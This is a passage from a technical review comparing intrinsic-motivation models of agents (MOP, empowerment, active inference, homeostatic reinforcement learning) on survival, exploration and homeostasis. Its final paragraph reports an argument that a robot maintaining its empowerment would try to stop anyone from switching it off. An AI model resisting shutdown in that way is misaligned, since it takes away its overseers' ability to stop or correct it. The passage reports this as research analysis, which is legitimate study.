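|---|---|---|---|
| On a source | 26% | 41% | 8% |
| One step away | 32% | 37% | 16% |
| Two or more steps away | 42% | 22% | 76% |

MOP spends more than three times as much time on the food sources as the random walker would, so it is far from indifferent to food. The active inference agent spends about five times as much time there as the random walker would. No value of d that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried gave the active inference agent as many journeys as MOP or as wide a spread over the grid.

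This result is informative because the two agents' actions are equally random. An agent can choose unpredictably and still stay in one area by stepping off a food source and back on again. The MOP agent instead drifts far from food and turns back only when its energy runs low.

### Why the active inference agent stays near food

In this grid, the agent can find food and information only at the same two sources. Visiting a source can refill the agent's store and also lets it see whether food is there. The experiment answers Kiefer's objection that the agent had nothing to learn, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it had to leave the food to learn something. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore widely in a world where many places hold hidden information.

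This formulation of expected free energy makes the sources more attractive still. When the agent is away from a source, its two possible readings of that source are equally likely, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of ambiguity at each step. The agent incurs this penalty for both sources on most squares, but for only the other source when it is on one. Its preferences cover position and energy but not the readings, so nothing offsets the penalty, even though the random readings do no harm.

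Suppose the agent has just found a source full. Staying there for another step also lowers risk by 0.50 nats, because the agent is unsure of its next energy level and prefers all living levels equally. In total, a step on the source scores 1.19 nats better than a step elsewhere. If the modellers had instead treated the readings as outcomes and made the agent prefer them all equally, the penalty for the coin flips would have cancelled out, leaving an advantage of 0.50 nats, which equals the amount the agent expects to learn about the source.

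The agent would probably still linger, because it would have to cross seven squares that offer no information to reach the other corner. But food would attract it less than half as strongly, while its aversion to death would stay the same. It might therefore roam more without dying sooner, and so come closer to MOP's combination of lifespan and exploration. Varying d can't test this, because d scales both the attraction to food and the aversion to death.

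Another version of active inference changes the result for a different reason. In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) include in G the entropy of the agent's predicted position at each future moment, averaged over its own random choices. They show that minimising this version of G combines ordinary reward maximisation with a search for varied states. In the four rooms, an agent equally likely to be on any of the 104 squares would gain 4.64 nats per step from the entropy term, so a preference for food of 0.001 nats would hardly matter.

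That agent still need not roam as a MOP agent does. It could pick a square at random and stay there, as in Viteri and colleagues' example for state-visitation entropy. So the version of active inference determines whether the agent's position is predictable, but its position can be unpredictable without constant movement.

### Was the contest fair?

In the 2026 experiment, the empowerment agent had the largest handicap, a horizon of only five steps. The two sources are eight moves apart, so an agent standing on one can't take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose the short horizon to limit computation. A ten-step horizon would require evaluating 9.8 million action sequences for each of about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief. They acknowledge that the short horizon keeps exploration local.

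Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation, but the sampling methods described earlier reduce it by estimating empowerment without listing every sequence. A modeller could also keep the five-step measure and use it as a discounted reward, as Ji and colleagues do, so that the agent could plan a long route to a state with high empowerment. Both comparisons used the greedy rule instead, so they provide good evidence about short-sighted empowerment agents but little about empowerment agents with the same foresight as MOP.

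The active inference agent looked far ahead, but its behaviour also depended on other modelling choices, including the cost of dying. The modellers set this cost to 100, although the preference value they give death elsewhere in the formula implies 1,382. At the higher cost, the agent lived much longer but used a much smaller part of the grid. The lower cost therefore increased exploration and reduced survival, so it does not suggest that the modellers were trying to make the agent look timid.

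Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that MOP "has no parameter to tune" and plot it as a single point beside a curve of active inference agents, but MOP has a discount factor, γ. Changing γ greatly changed the odds of choosing life at the fork described earlier, and varying it in the food world would probably give MOP its own curve. Comparing two curves would be more informative than comparing a curve with a point. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report that changing the size of the energy store, the energy in the food and the rate at which food returns leaves the relative results much the same.

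Kiefer also pointed out that the 2024 experiments set β to zero by default, and the 2026 experiment does the same. With β above zero, a MOP agent would also be rewarded for not knowing whether it was about to eat. This might draw it towards the sources, the only places where its energy is unpredictable. The comparison therefore covers the MOP agent with the least incentive to seek uncertain food.

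His argument about the entropy of plans, described earlier, applies here too. The agents with low d vary their choices, but when they evaluate a future state, they assign no value to the freedom to choose there. If the active inference agent valued this freedom, much of the remaining gap might close.

The choice of measure matters more than any of these settings. The papers score agents on the variety of their behaviour, which MOP maximises. An agent built to produce varied actions should score highest on that measure, just as an empowerment agent should score highest on a measure of control. The result isn't wholly circular, because with β at zero MOP is not directly rewarded for journeys or for squares visited. But the scoring still favours lively behaviour. On lifespan alone, the best agent in the 2026 study is the active inference agent that hardly moves.

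Viteri and colleagues, who did not help develop MOP, assess agents differently, by how much an agent's experience reveals about which of several possible worlds it is in. In one of their examples, a machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display. Alternatively, it can keep the display, which responds to its buttons but from which the agent learns nothing. An agent that maximises empowerment always keeps the display, because controlling it provides one bit of empowerment each time it responds.

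MOP also does poorly on this measure in the five-state example described earlier. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent avoids such failures if it maximizes the total undiscounted information it gains about which world is the real one, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and it gives each of them some probability. This objective is close to the information term in active inference, so active inference might well do better than the others on this measure, as long as its preferences didn't lead it to pursue something else.

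Their examples are mathematical and use separate environments, so they don't repeat the comparison of the three agents. Friston and Constant (2026) don't repeat it either, because they study empowerment within an active inference agent in a T-shaped maze. No group outside Moreno-Bote's seems to have run all three agents in the same environment. A replication would be most useful if supporters of each theory chose the settings for their own agent, and if the environment had food, information and room to move in different places.

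## Does survival follow from the objective, or is it built into the model?

In the experiments described so far, all three kinds of agent usually look for food before they starve. MOP's supporters say this follows from MOP's objective alone, because death ends all future variety, so an agent that seeks variety avoids death without being told to. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that MOP "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

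Under MOP, life has value only for the variety it allows. An animal that can only ever do one thing has the same value as a dead one. Suppose an agent must choose between a cage, where it has two actions and never dies, and open country, where it has nine actions and a small, constant risk of death at each step. With β at zero and a discount factor of 0.99, it prefers open country as long as the risk is below about 2.2 per cent per step. At that limit it would live for about 46 steps on average. An active inference agent that preferred all living states equally and death much less would probably choose the cage.

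### How the simulations define death

In the four-room world, every state with zero energy is absorbing, and the only action available there is to do nothing. For the pole on a cart, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues add a variable with two values, alive and dead. The variable switches to dead when the pole leans too far or the cart leaves its track, and from then on the agent can't push.

A real motor could still push a cart whose pole had fallen. If the simulation allowed this and the track had no ends, the agent would have the same five pushes in every state. With β at zero, every state would then have the same value, so a MOP agent would push at random and let the pole fall. The rule about death makes it keep the pole up. An agent that seeks empowerment favours the upright position without such a rule, because its pushes have large and predictable effects there.

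In the food world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, death depends on this kind of rule. As written, their energy equation would revive an animal that starved on a food corner, raising its energy from 0 to 14 when the food came back. The animal stays dead because the modellers end the episode at zero energy and set the value of every zero-energy state to zero.

Without that step, an animal that ran out of energy on a food corner would be stuck only until the food returned. An empty corner refills with probability 0.2 at each step, so the wait would average about five steps. By calculation from the paper's rules, with β at zero, being there with no energy would be worth about 95 per cent as much as being there with 14 units, so a MOP agent would have little reason to avoid running out of energy there.

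Real animals die and don't come back, so it is reasonable to put death in the model. But the modeller decides what kills the agent and that death is permanent. Only the conclusion that death is bad follows from MOP itself, whereas a conventional modeller would write it in as a reward or penalty.

### Kiefer's objection

Kiefer disputes that conclusion. The simulations treat death as a permanent state with no entropy. He argues that death is physically a breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its environment, which leads towards thermal equilibrium. The entropy that the agent causes falls, but the entropy of the whole system rises, so other things being equal, death should attract an agent that maximises entropy.

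According to Kiefer, MOP agents avoid death only because the model already separates the agent from its environment, which he compares to giving the agent a "sense of self". He regards this separation as a hidden version of the controllability constraint in empowerment and active inference.

Kiefer gives no numbers, so the following calculation is this report's own. Suppose a living agent always has five actions with predictable results. With α at 1, it earns ln 5, or 1.61 nats, per step. Suppose that death leaves it with one action but scatters its remains at random over 100 microstates (detailed physical arrangements) at every step. Death then earns β ln 100, or 4.61β nats, per step. Death is worth more than life when

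β > ln 5 / ln 100 ≈ 0.35

The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both totals equally. It does affect how strongly the agent prefers the better option. At the fork between life and death described earlier, with γ = 0.9, the softmax rule gives these odds:

| β | Reward per step when dead | Odds at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 1,953,125 to 1 for life |
| 0.2 | 0.92 nats | about 490 to 1 for life |
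| 0.35 | 1.61 nats | about even |
| 0.5 | 2.30 nats | 512 to 1 for death |
| 1 | 4.61 nats | 512 billion to 1 for death |

With a million microstates, the threshold would fall to about 0.12, and it approaches zero as the number of microstates grows. At β = 0, the setting most MOP experiments use, dying never scores higher than surviving, however many microstates there are.

Some of them do set β to 1. In the version of the cart experiment where pushes sometimes fail, a living agent can earn at most 2.20 nats per step at that setting. The simulated wreck of a crashed cart stays still, so the agent doesn't try to crash. If the wreck had jumped at random among 100 positions, the agent would have earned 4.61 nats per step after crashing, and it would have tried to crash.

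### What kind of entropy would tempt the agent?

The objection also depends on which kind of entropy death increases. MOP rewards unpredictability in the next state given the present one, so the objection requires the remains to keep moving unpredictably. Thermal equilibrium has high entropy because many microstates are compatible with what an observer can measure, which is a different property. If the model tracked every particle and the particles obeyed deterministic laws, the next state would be fully predictable, and death would earn nothing at any β.

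If the remains scattered once and then lay still, dying would add 4.61β nats only once. At γ = 0.9, the living agent's future has a value of about 16 nats, so dying would have the higher value only if β were above 3.

Randomness elsewhere in the world doesn't favour death either. An agent with β above zero gains from a pet that wanders, but it gains equally alive or dead, provided the model keeps the pet moving after the agent dies. Only the unpredictability that death adds can make it preferable. If life already included random events worth 2.08β nats per step (eight equally likely outcomes), the threshold in the example would rise from 0.35 to 0.64.

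Kiefer's objection is therefore weak as a prediction about most existing MOP agents, but Kiefer is right about where their preference for life comes from. When β is zero, MOP rewards only variety among the available actions, and the modeller has already decided that death leaves only one action available. That decision sets the boundary between agent and environment that Kiefer has in mind.

### Why the number of actions matters

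Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' own test of a variant of MOP supports this diagnosis. In the variant, described earlier, the agent loses reward by departing from a default policy of choosing evenly among the available actions, so death has the same value as life. Its reward in state s is

−D[π‖uniform] = H(A|s) − ln N(s)

where N(s) is the number of actions available. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated this agent in the four rooms, with nine actions in every living state, it walked at random and soon died.

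The same equation can be turned round:

H(A|s) = −D[π‖uniform] + ln N(s)

MOP with β at zero is the random walker's objective plus a bonus of ln N(s) for being in a state with N(s) actions. With nine actions in every living state, the bonus is 2.20 nats for each step alive and zero once the agent is dead. This has the same form as the survival reward that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give to their conventional agents. It also counts as extrinsic under their 2024 definition, because ln N(s) depends on neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) argues that survival can be reduced to reinforcement learning with a specific reward function. The count of actions in MOP already appears to provide such a reward.

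MOP's supporters can fairly reply that nobody chose the figure of 2.20 to make the agent want to live. It follows from what a living body can do, and a dead body can't act. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues connect the idea with affordances, the psychological term for the actions a situation offers. They leave open how an agent would learn which actions are available.

A modeller can describe the same dead agent as having one action, or as having nine actions that all leave it exactly where it is. With β at zero, MOP assigns death a value of zero under the first description. Under the second, it assigns death the same value as being alive with nine actions, so an agent would have no reason to avoid it.

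Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider a default policy that chooses uniformly among the same nine actions in every state, including death. A dead agent then loses 2.20 nats per step. This default only subtracts a constant from MOP's reward, so the preference for life is fully restored. They find this default hard to justify because it includes actions that a dead agent can't take. The comparison shows that survival depends on modelling death as a state with fewer available actions, rather than one where the same actions have no effect.

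### Does it matter where an empowerment agent dies?

Kiefer's objection doesn't apply to empowerment. A corpse has zero empowerment, the lowest possible score, whether it has nine useless actions or one, because none of them affects what follows. Random scattering doesn't raise the score either, since empowerment excludes noise that the agent doesn't control.

Survival was part of the original motivation for empowerment. Aubret and colleagues write that researchers developed it to find a local utility function that could make an organism's survival possible. Jung and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities fully determine empowerment, so no one has to specify a reward.

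However, those probabilities include the rules about death, and the modeller must also decide which deaths count as different outcomes. In the four-room world, a dead agent keeps its location, so deaths in different squares count as different outcomes. Suppose an agent on open ground has nine actions and looks five steps ahead. With plenty of energy, it can reach 121 squares, which gives 6.92 bits. With two units of energy left and no food in reach, it can choose among 25 squares to die in, which still gives 4.64 bits.

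If the modeller treated all deaths as one outcome, the second figure would be zero. The agent's empowerment would also drop to zero when it had five units left, whereas in the first version it is as high with five units as with fifty. Merging the outcomes therefore gives the agent an earlier and much stronger reason to look for food, although its body and surroundings are unchanged.

Empowerment also counts the ability to die as a form of control. Suppose an agent has five actions (four moves and staying put) and a horizon of two steps. Next to a long wall, it can reach nine squares, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. If a cliff replaces the wall, the agent can still reach those nine squares, but it can also fall. Its empowerment rises to 3.32 bits if all falls count as one outcome, and to 3.58 bits if falls in different places count as different outcomes.

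The agent won't jump off the cliff, because it would have no empowerment afterwards, but it prefers the cliff's edge to the foot of the wall. Ji and colleagues left health out of their survival game for a related reason. Empowerment gives an agent a reason to stay alive, but over a short horizon it can also draw the agent towards places where death is one of the outcomes it can reach.

### The price of dying in active inference

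The modeller gives active inference agents an explicit reason to avoid death by assigning it a low prior preference. Kiefer describes this as the agent's survival instinct. Departures from the agent's preferred states have high free energy, so it avoids them. In the food world, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote give zero energy a preference value of one in a million. The penalty for each step of being dead is therefore −ln(10⁻⁶), or 13.8 nats. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for being dead for ever is 100 times as large, which is the figure of 1,382 mentioned earlier.

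They also set the penalty for death to zero, making death as preferred as any living state. At inverse temperatures up to about 2.5, the agent then valued being nearly dead above having a full store of energy, so the objective rewarded it for starving. This is probably because a living agent incurs an ambiguity penalty of up to 1.39 nats per step for its uninformative readings of the two food sources, while a dead agent incurs none.

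Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a cost of 100 in their main experiments because the agent then both survived and explored. By their formula, this cost implies a preference value of 0.37 for death, compared with 1 for a living state. In this version of active inference, survival depends on a number that the modeller sets, and changing that number also changes how the agent behaves while alive.

MOP also has an implicit penalty for dying. In the same world, an agent has at most five actions, so with β at zero and a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth at most ln 5 / (1 − 0.99), or 161 nats. It loses all of that if it dies. With a discount factor of 0.999, the maximum would be 1,609 nats. The modeller therefore sets the penalty indirectly, by choosing the discount factor and the list of actions.

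### The reply from MOP's side

In their 2026 paper, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept much of Kiefer's argument. They report his view that the constraint keeping the agent alive is explicit in active inference and implicit in MOP. They argue that MOP's treatment of terminal states gives rise to a mechanism for survival, though they acknowledge that MOP might seem to lack one. They suggest that both theories combine pressure to explore with pressure to stay viable.

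This is close to a concession, because it attributes survival to how the model treats death. They still see an advantage in MOP because it needs no engineered rewards or strongly specified preferences, and they say they tuned no parameters to produce its behaviour. They don't answer the physical part of the objection, that death might have more entropy than life, but the question doesn't arise in their experiments because they set β to zero.

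Kiefer had also wondered whether pure MOP agents would do as well in less predictable worlds, where avoiding risk matters more. In the food world, these agents find food under uncertainty, but the most cautious active inference agents live much longer.

A stronger reply would use a model in which death is not a special state. The modeller could simulate a body whose muscles weaken as its energy falls, so that the agent loses actions one by one. The experiment would then show whether MOP still keeps the agent alive when the body's own workings reduce its options.

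### Ringstrom's self-preserving agent

In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) models survival through the agent's physiology. His Self-Preserving Agent has a simulated physiology and can get trapped in an absorbing state if it fails to work out and carry out policies that reach its goals. It uses neither a reward signal nor reward maximisation. Ringstrom introduces a new class of Bellman equations, Operator Bellman Equations, to handle tasks that change over time and depend on what the agent has already done. According to a passage quoted in a forum post about the paper, also titled *Reward is not necessary*, the framework can represent energy or wealth with a floor and a ceiling, as well as which objects the agent holds. These are part of the agent's state, so they can influence its choices in later tasks.

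Replacing rewards with tasks raises the question of which tasks are worth doing. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which builds on Ringstrom's work, acknowledges that this seems to "trade one quandary for another". It judges a plan by how much it changes the agent's empowerment, which it calls valence. The agent works out how to complete a task, even one far in the future, then compares its empowerment before and after. For example, a key has value if holding it lets the agent do more or sustain itself better.

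Suppose the agent on open ground has ten units of energy and the nearest food is eight steps away. Its five-step empowerment is 6.92 bits. A plan that reaches and eats the food loses none of this. A plan that wanders away from the food for eight steps loses 2.28 bits, and one that wanders until the agent starves loses all 6.92. Because the agent evaluates empowerment at the end of a plan, it can take account of food much further than five steps away. The greedy empowerment agents in the earlier comparison couldn't respond to anything beyond their horizon.

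Ringstrom's agent is good evidence that a system can preserve itself without a reward for living, but it relies on an absorbing state as much as MOP does. The modeller specifies the physiology, including the conditions that trap the agent. Valence explains that the agent should avoid being trapped because it would lose control over its future. This explanation is better than MOP's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on whether the modeller describes a dead agent as having one action or nine useless ones.

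## Do these agents keep their internal states stable against disturbance?

Regulation comes in three grades. The least demanding is viability, which means staying within survivable bounds. The next is homeostasis, which means returning to a set point after a disturbance. The most demanding is anticipatory regulation, or allostasis, in which the agent acts before the disturbance arrives, as when an animal drinks before a long dry journey.

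### How many responses does a regulator need?

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a condition in the 1950s that any regulator has to meet. His law of requisite variety states that a regulator can cancel different disturbances only if it has enough different responses. In this example, the weather pushes an animal's temperature down by one degree, leaves it alone or pushes it up by one degree:

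| Weather | Shiver (+1) | Do nothing | Pant (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spell (−1) | Normal | 1 too cold | 2 too cold |
| Mild (0) | 1 too warm | Normal | 1 too cold |
| Heatwave (+1) | 2 too warm | 1 too warm | Normal |

With all three responses, the animal can end up at its normal temperature in any weather. If it can't pant, it ends a heatwave at least one degree too warm. If it can only do nothing, its temperature follows the weather.

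In every column of the table, each kind of weather gives a different result. Under this condition, an animal with R responses to D disturbances must end up with at least D/R different outcomes. The same limit applies in bits. Three equally likely kinds of weather have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and two responses can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 0.58 bits of variation must remain. The animal that can't pant ends up normal two times in three and too warm one time in three, which leaves 0.92 bits.

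Thick fur makes different kinds of weather have the same effect on an animal, so the animal needs fewer responses. But having enough responses doesn't guarantee regulation, because the animal must also know what the weather is and choose the response that cancels its effect.

Kiefer relates Ashby's law to empowerment, which also combines variety with control. In the table, an animal that knows the weather has 1.58 bits of empowerment in every row, because it can bring about three different temperatures. It has the same empowerment whether it returns to normal or makes itself two degrees too cold, so empowerment measures its capacity to regulate its temperature but gives it no reason to do so.

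MOP fits the law less well. If the weather is part of the animal's state, a perfect regulator always shivers in the cold and pants in the heat, so its policy entropy is zero. A MOP agent with β = 0 would gain variety by sometimes choosing the wrong response, as long as the mistake wasn't dangerous.

### Energy that rises and falls

In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's food world, the MOP animal wanders until its energy store is about half empty, then heads for food. This keeps it alive, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat food only as a means to varied behaviour, so the animal has no reason to keep its energy at any particular level.

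An animal with a set point would correct departures in both directions. A MOP animal with 28 units does nothing to bring its energy down, so its turning point is not a set point. Its energy still falls, because every step uses some. An experimenter who saw this fall would need to compare the animal with one that did nothing before calling it regulation.

The empowerment agent in the four-room world has no set point for energy either, because hunger lowers its empowerment only when it is close to starving.

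The cautious active inference agent keeps its energy much steadier because it rarely leaves its food source. The rules of the food world imply that an agent that never left would have about 27 of its 30 units on average. With equal preferences for all living states, the agent would have no reason to correct a fall from 27 to 20 except to avoid starvation.

### Danger at both ends

Energy kills these agents only when it is too low, but a body can also be too hot or too cold. Limits on both sides can produce something like a set point without anyone writing one in. Suppose an agent can survive at seven temperature levels, from −3 to +3. At each step it can go up one level, go down one level or stay put. Anything beyond the range is fatal, and all deaths count as one outcome. The table gives the agent's empowerment three steps ahead, and the time that a MOP agent with β at zero and very long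 foresight (γ close to 1) would spend at each distance from the middle:

| Temperature level | Outcomes within three steps | Empowerment | MOP's share of time | Equal time on every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.81 bits | 25% | 14% |
| −1 or +1 | 7 | 2.81 bits | 43% | 29% |
| −2 or +2 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 25% | 29% |
| −3 or +3 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 7% | 29% |

If a disturbance pushes the greedy empowerment agent to +3, it goes straight back to within one level of the middle, which is a loose kind of homeostasis. But if the agent looks only one step ahead, or six or more, every survivable level has the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to return.

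The MOP agent also tends to return to the middle, but less reliably. At +3, it cools with probability 0.65 and otherwise stays where it is. At +1, it moves towards the middle with probability 0.38 and away from it with probability 0.27. It avoids the edges because it has fewer safe choices there. It stays alive, but it spends about a third of its time two or more levels from the middle, which would be poor performance for a thermostat.

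### A set point as a preference

Active inference can represent homeostasis directly through prior preferences, which Kiefer describes as modelling homeostatic set points. In the temperature example, the modeller could make the preference for a level x steps from the middle proportional to exp(−x²/2). Compared with the middle, the penalty per time step would then be 0.5 nats higher one level away, 2 nats higher two levels away and 4.5 nats higher three levels away. An agent that minimises risk returns to the middle by the shortest route and stays there. If it preferred all seven levels equally, it would be indifferent between all the predictable plans that kept it alive.

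The set point in active inference is a distribution, so an agent can choose a fluctuating temperature over a steady one. Suppose it can choose between a room where its temperature is always exactly 0 and one where its temperature varies at random with the same distribution as its preferences. The agent observes its temperature without error, so neither room adds ambiguity. The steady room has a risk of 0.92 nats because the agent predicts a single temperature there, while its preferences are spread over many. The fluctuating room has a risk of zero, so the agent chooses it. A modeller who wants a steady temperature must therefore make the preferences narrow, which reduces the difference between the rooms.

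### Does the free energy principle explain homeostasis?

According to the free energy principle, which is broader than active inference, a system that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it were minimising the surprise of its own states. Living things stay within a limited range of bodily states, so homeostasis might seem to follow from the principle without anyone specifying a set point.

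Biehl, Pollock and Kanai challenged the mathematics in 2021. They argued that important steps in the original derivation require assumptions that its proponents had not stated, and they gave counterexamples to one of its central lemmas. They also found that different papers used definitions of the Markov blanket that weren't equivalent. (A Markov blanket is the set of states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other.)

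In 2022, Aguilera and colleagues examined the principle in linear systems with noise and weak connections between their parts, which are among the simplest systems it could cover. They found that its requirements held only in a very narrow range of cases. This range excludes systems that act on their surroundings differently from how their surroundings act on them, as most living things do. They also objected that the derivation treats the average motion of a system as if it were the motion of its average state. The two generally differ because a system's past interactions affect what it does next.

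Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, defend the principle against a different criticism, that its supporters mistake features of their models for features of organisms. Their defence makes clear that the principle applies to systems that already have a partition into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. They call this separation an imperative for existence, because something indistinguishable from its surroundings would not be a thing. They also write that the associated mathematics formalises a truism, that systems on average do what they do on average.

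On this reading, the principle assumes the stability that a theory of homeostasis should explain. For example, a mammal's temperature might stay within half a degree of normal while a lizard's varies eight times as widely. If both temperatures follow bell curves, the lizard's average surprise is 3 bits higher. But each animal is in states typical of its own kind, so the principle describes both equally well. It doesn't explain why the mammal burns food to hold its temperature steady and the lizard doesn't.

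Ramstead and colleagues can reply that a principle in physics need not supply the mechanism. That is reasonable, since a physicist who uses the principle of least action still has to specify the forces. The mathematical objections therefore don't prevent an active inference program from regulating its temperature. The program does so because a modeller gave it suitable preferences and an accurate enough model, whether or not the general principle holds.

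### Reward as relief from a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning puts the set point at the centre of the theory. Keramati and Gutkin introduced it in 2011 and developed it further in 2014. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory and its later uses. The agent has several internal variables hᵢ, such as stored energy and water, and each has a set point hᵢ*. Its drive is the distance from all the set points together:

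d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n)

If m and n are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. When an outcome changes the internal state by K, the reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = d(H) − d(H + K)

With m = 4 and n = 2, food has these rewards:

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Food eaten | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
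| 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The same mouthful is worth three times as much to the hungrier animal, and thirst lowers its value. Yoshida and colleagues report that this kind of competition between needs also appears in animal behaviour. Two units of food are worth less than twice as much as one, so the animal prefers one unit for certain to a coin toss between two units and none. Eating far past the set point has a negative reward, which gives the agent a reason to stop that the MOP and empowerment agents lack.

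These effects depend on the drive function's exponents, m and n. If m equals n and the animal has only one need, a unit of food is worth 1 at any level of hunger, provided it doesn't take the animal past its set point. The agent's response to deprivation therefore depends on the shape of the drive function the modeller chooses, as well as on the chosen set point.

An agent rewarded for relief might seem to have a reason to starve itself and then enjoy a large meal. The theory rules this out because becoming hungrier has a negative reward. For any route that ends at the set point,

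total discounted reward = d₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted deviation,

where d₀ is the drive at the start. An agent that maximises reward therefore also minimises its deviation from the set point over time. Suppose its drive starts at 4 and γ is 0.9. Returning at once earns a reward of 4, while falling by 1 at each of four steps earns 3.44. Without discounting, both routes would earn 4, and the agent would have no reason to hurry.

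### Acting before the cold arrives

The same objective can produce anticipatory regulation. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, a bell rings before a simulated animal is exposed to cold. Before the animal learns what the bell means, its temperature drops in every trial. After learning, it starts to shiver when it hears the bell, which raises its temperature above the set point just before the cold lowers it. It doesn't shiver without the bell, so it has learned to prepare for a particular event.

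Whether the agent anticipates a disturbance can depend on how much more a large deviation counts than a small one. Suppose the cold lowers an animal's temperature by two degrees, and shivering beforehand raises it by one. If the animal shivers beforehand, it is one degree too warm and then one degree too cold. If it doesn't, it is at its set point and then two degrees too cold. In both cases, its temperature then returns to the set point. If drive is the square of the deviation and the discount factor γ is 0.9, preparation reduces the discounted total from 3.6 to 1.9. If drive is the plain distance from the set point, preparation slightly increases the total, from 1.8 to 1.9.

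Yoshida and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent should temporarily move away from its set point. An infection disturbs the immune system, and a fever takes body temperature further from normal but helps end the infection. An agent that looks ahead may accept the fever because it reduces the total deviation over a longer period. Its set point for temperature hasn't changed, but an observer who watched only the thermometer could conclude that it has, or that the agent regulates badly.

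An active inference agent could plan the same response to the bell as a homeostatic reinforcement learning agent, if it had a narrow preference for normal temperature and a model of what the bell predicts. MOP and empowerment agents also plan. A MOP animal acts in advance when it leaves for food well before it starves, but it does so to stay out of danger. If it predicted mild cold that would leave it safely alive with as many choices as before, it would have no reason to shiver.

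Homeostatic reinforcement learning reaches all three grades of regulation in these simulations, but it builds in more than the other theories because the modeller specifies the internal variables, their set points and the shape of the drive. Its reward is extrinsic by the MOP definition, since it is a fixed function of states and outcomes. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that the drive function's properties fit curves of survival probability in nature, which would give the set points an evolutionary origin. They also regard intrinsic motivation as complementary, since an animal that has found water still has to explore to find food.

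### Seeking a predictable world

In *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), the agent instead learns what counts as normal from its own experience. It keeps a running estimate p of how often it has been in each kind of state during the current episode. When it reaches state s, its reward is ln p(s), so familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. If it estimates a probability of 0.8 for standing and 0.1 for lying on the ground, standing earns −0.22 and lying down earns −2.30.

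The estimate changes with the agent's experience, so the same state may earn more reward later. Berseth and colleagues include the estimate in the agent's state so the agent can plan for that change. In their illustration, a robot exposed to the weather builds a shelter. The shelter is unfamiliar at first, but the robot's experiences inside it soon become predictable. The shelter blocks disturbances, as the animal's thick fur does. Building it takes foresight because the robot must accept some surprise now to have less later.

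Berseth and colleagues tested the method in worlds that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful:

| World | Source of disturbance | Result without a task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | New blocks pile up | Learns to play, clearing rows |
| Two scenes from the video game Doom | Enemies throw fireballs | Learns to play, including shooting enemies |
| Maze with pursuers | Enemies chase the agent | Reaches a safe room they can't enter |
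| Simulated humanoid | A cliff, a moving platform or random forces and thrown objects | Learns to balance and avoid falls |

The humanoid test comes closest to homeostasis, because the experimenters disturb the robot's body and count the episodes in which it doesn't fall. But staying upright involves posture and position, and the robot has no energy store or temperature to regulate. Berseth and colleagues also found that adding their reward to an ordinary task reward sped up learning more than novelty-seeking methods did.

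Whether minimising surprise produces purposeful behaviour depends on how much the environment disturbs the agent. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a static environment may find a predictable policy trivially, for example by standing still. A novelty-seeking agent has the reverse problem, because it can find novelty in a turbulent environment just by watching but has to act to find any in a static one.

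The learned standard is also unrelated to health. An agent that has been cold for most of an episode will find cold familiar and may act to stay cold. Surprise minimisation does not penalise death either, since a motionless body in a constant state would be highly predictable. In these tests, agents that survive usually encounter more predictable states, because falling over or losing at Tetris brings unfamiliar ones.

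*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an agent that chooses between minimising and maximising surprise. It picks whichever objective produces the larger percentage change in the entropy of its states, compared with a random agent. Suppose a random agent has an entropy of 4 bits in a turbulent world, and the learning agent can lower this to 2 bits or raise it to 4.4. Lowering it is a 50 per cent change and raising it is only 10 per cent, so the agent seeks stability. In a quiet world where a random agent has 1 bit, the agent would instead raise entropy if it could reach 3 bits, a 200 per cent change.

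This addresses the problem of idleness, but the agent stops pursuing stability whenever the world is calm, while an animal that needs a steady temperature still needs it in calm conditions. Whether or not the world is calm, the agent pursues influence over how surprising its experience is, which is closer to empowerment than to homeostasis.

### Keeping the ability to act

Supporters of empowerment answer the lack of a set point differently. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment itself is the variable an agent needs to maintain. They draw on enactivism, the view in cognitive science that living things give their surroundings meaning by acting to preserve themselves. An agent with no influence over what it perceives can't get food or repair itself, so they treat zero empowerment as the boundary of viability.

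Empowerment can reveal failures that an energy gauge misses. A robot that has been switched off may have a full battery, but its empowerment is zero. Guckelsberger and Salge infer that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop anyone from switching it off. They also describe this maintenance as usefully circular, because an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero keeps the ability to continue doing so, and they call it second-order homeostasis.

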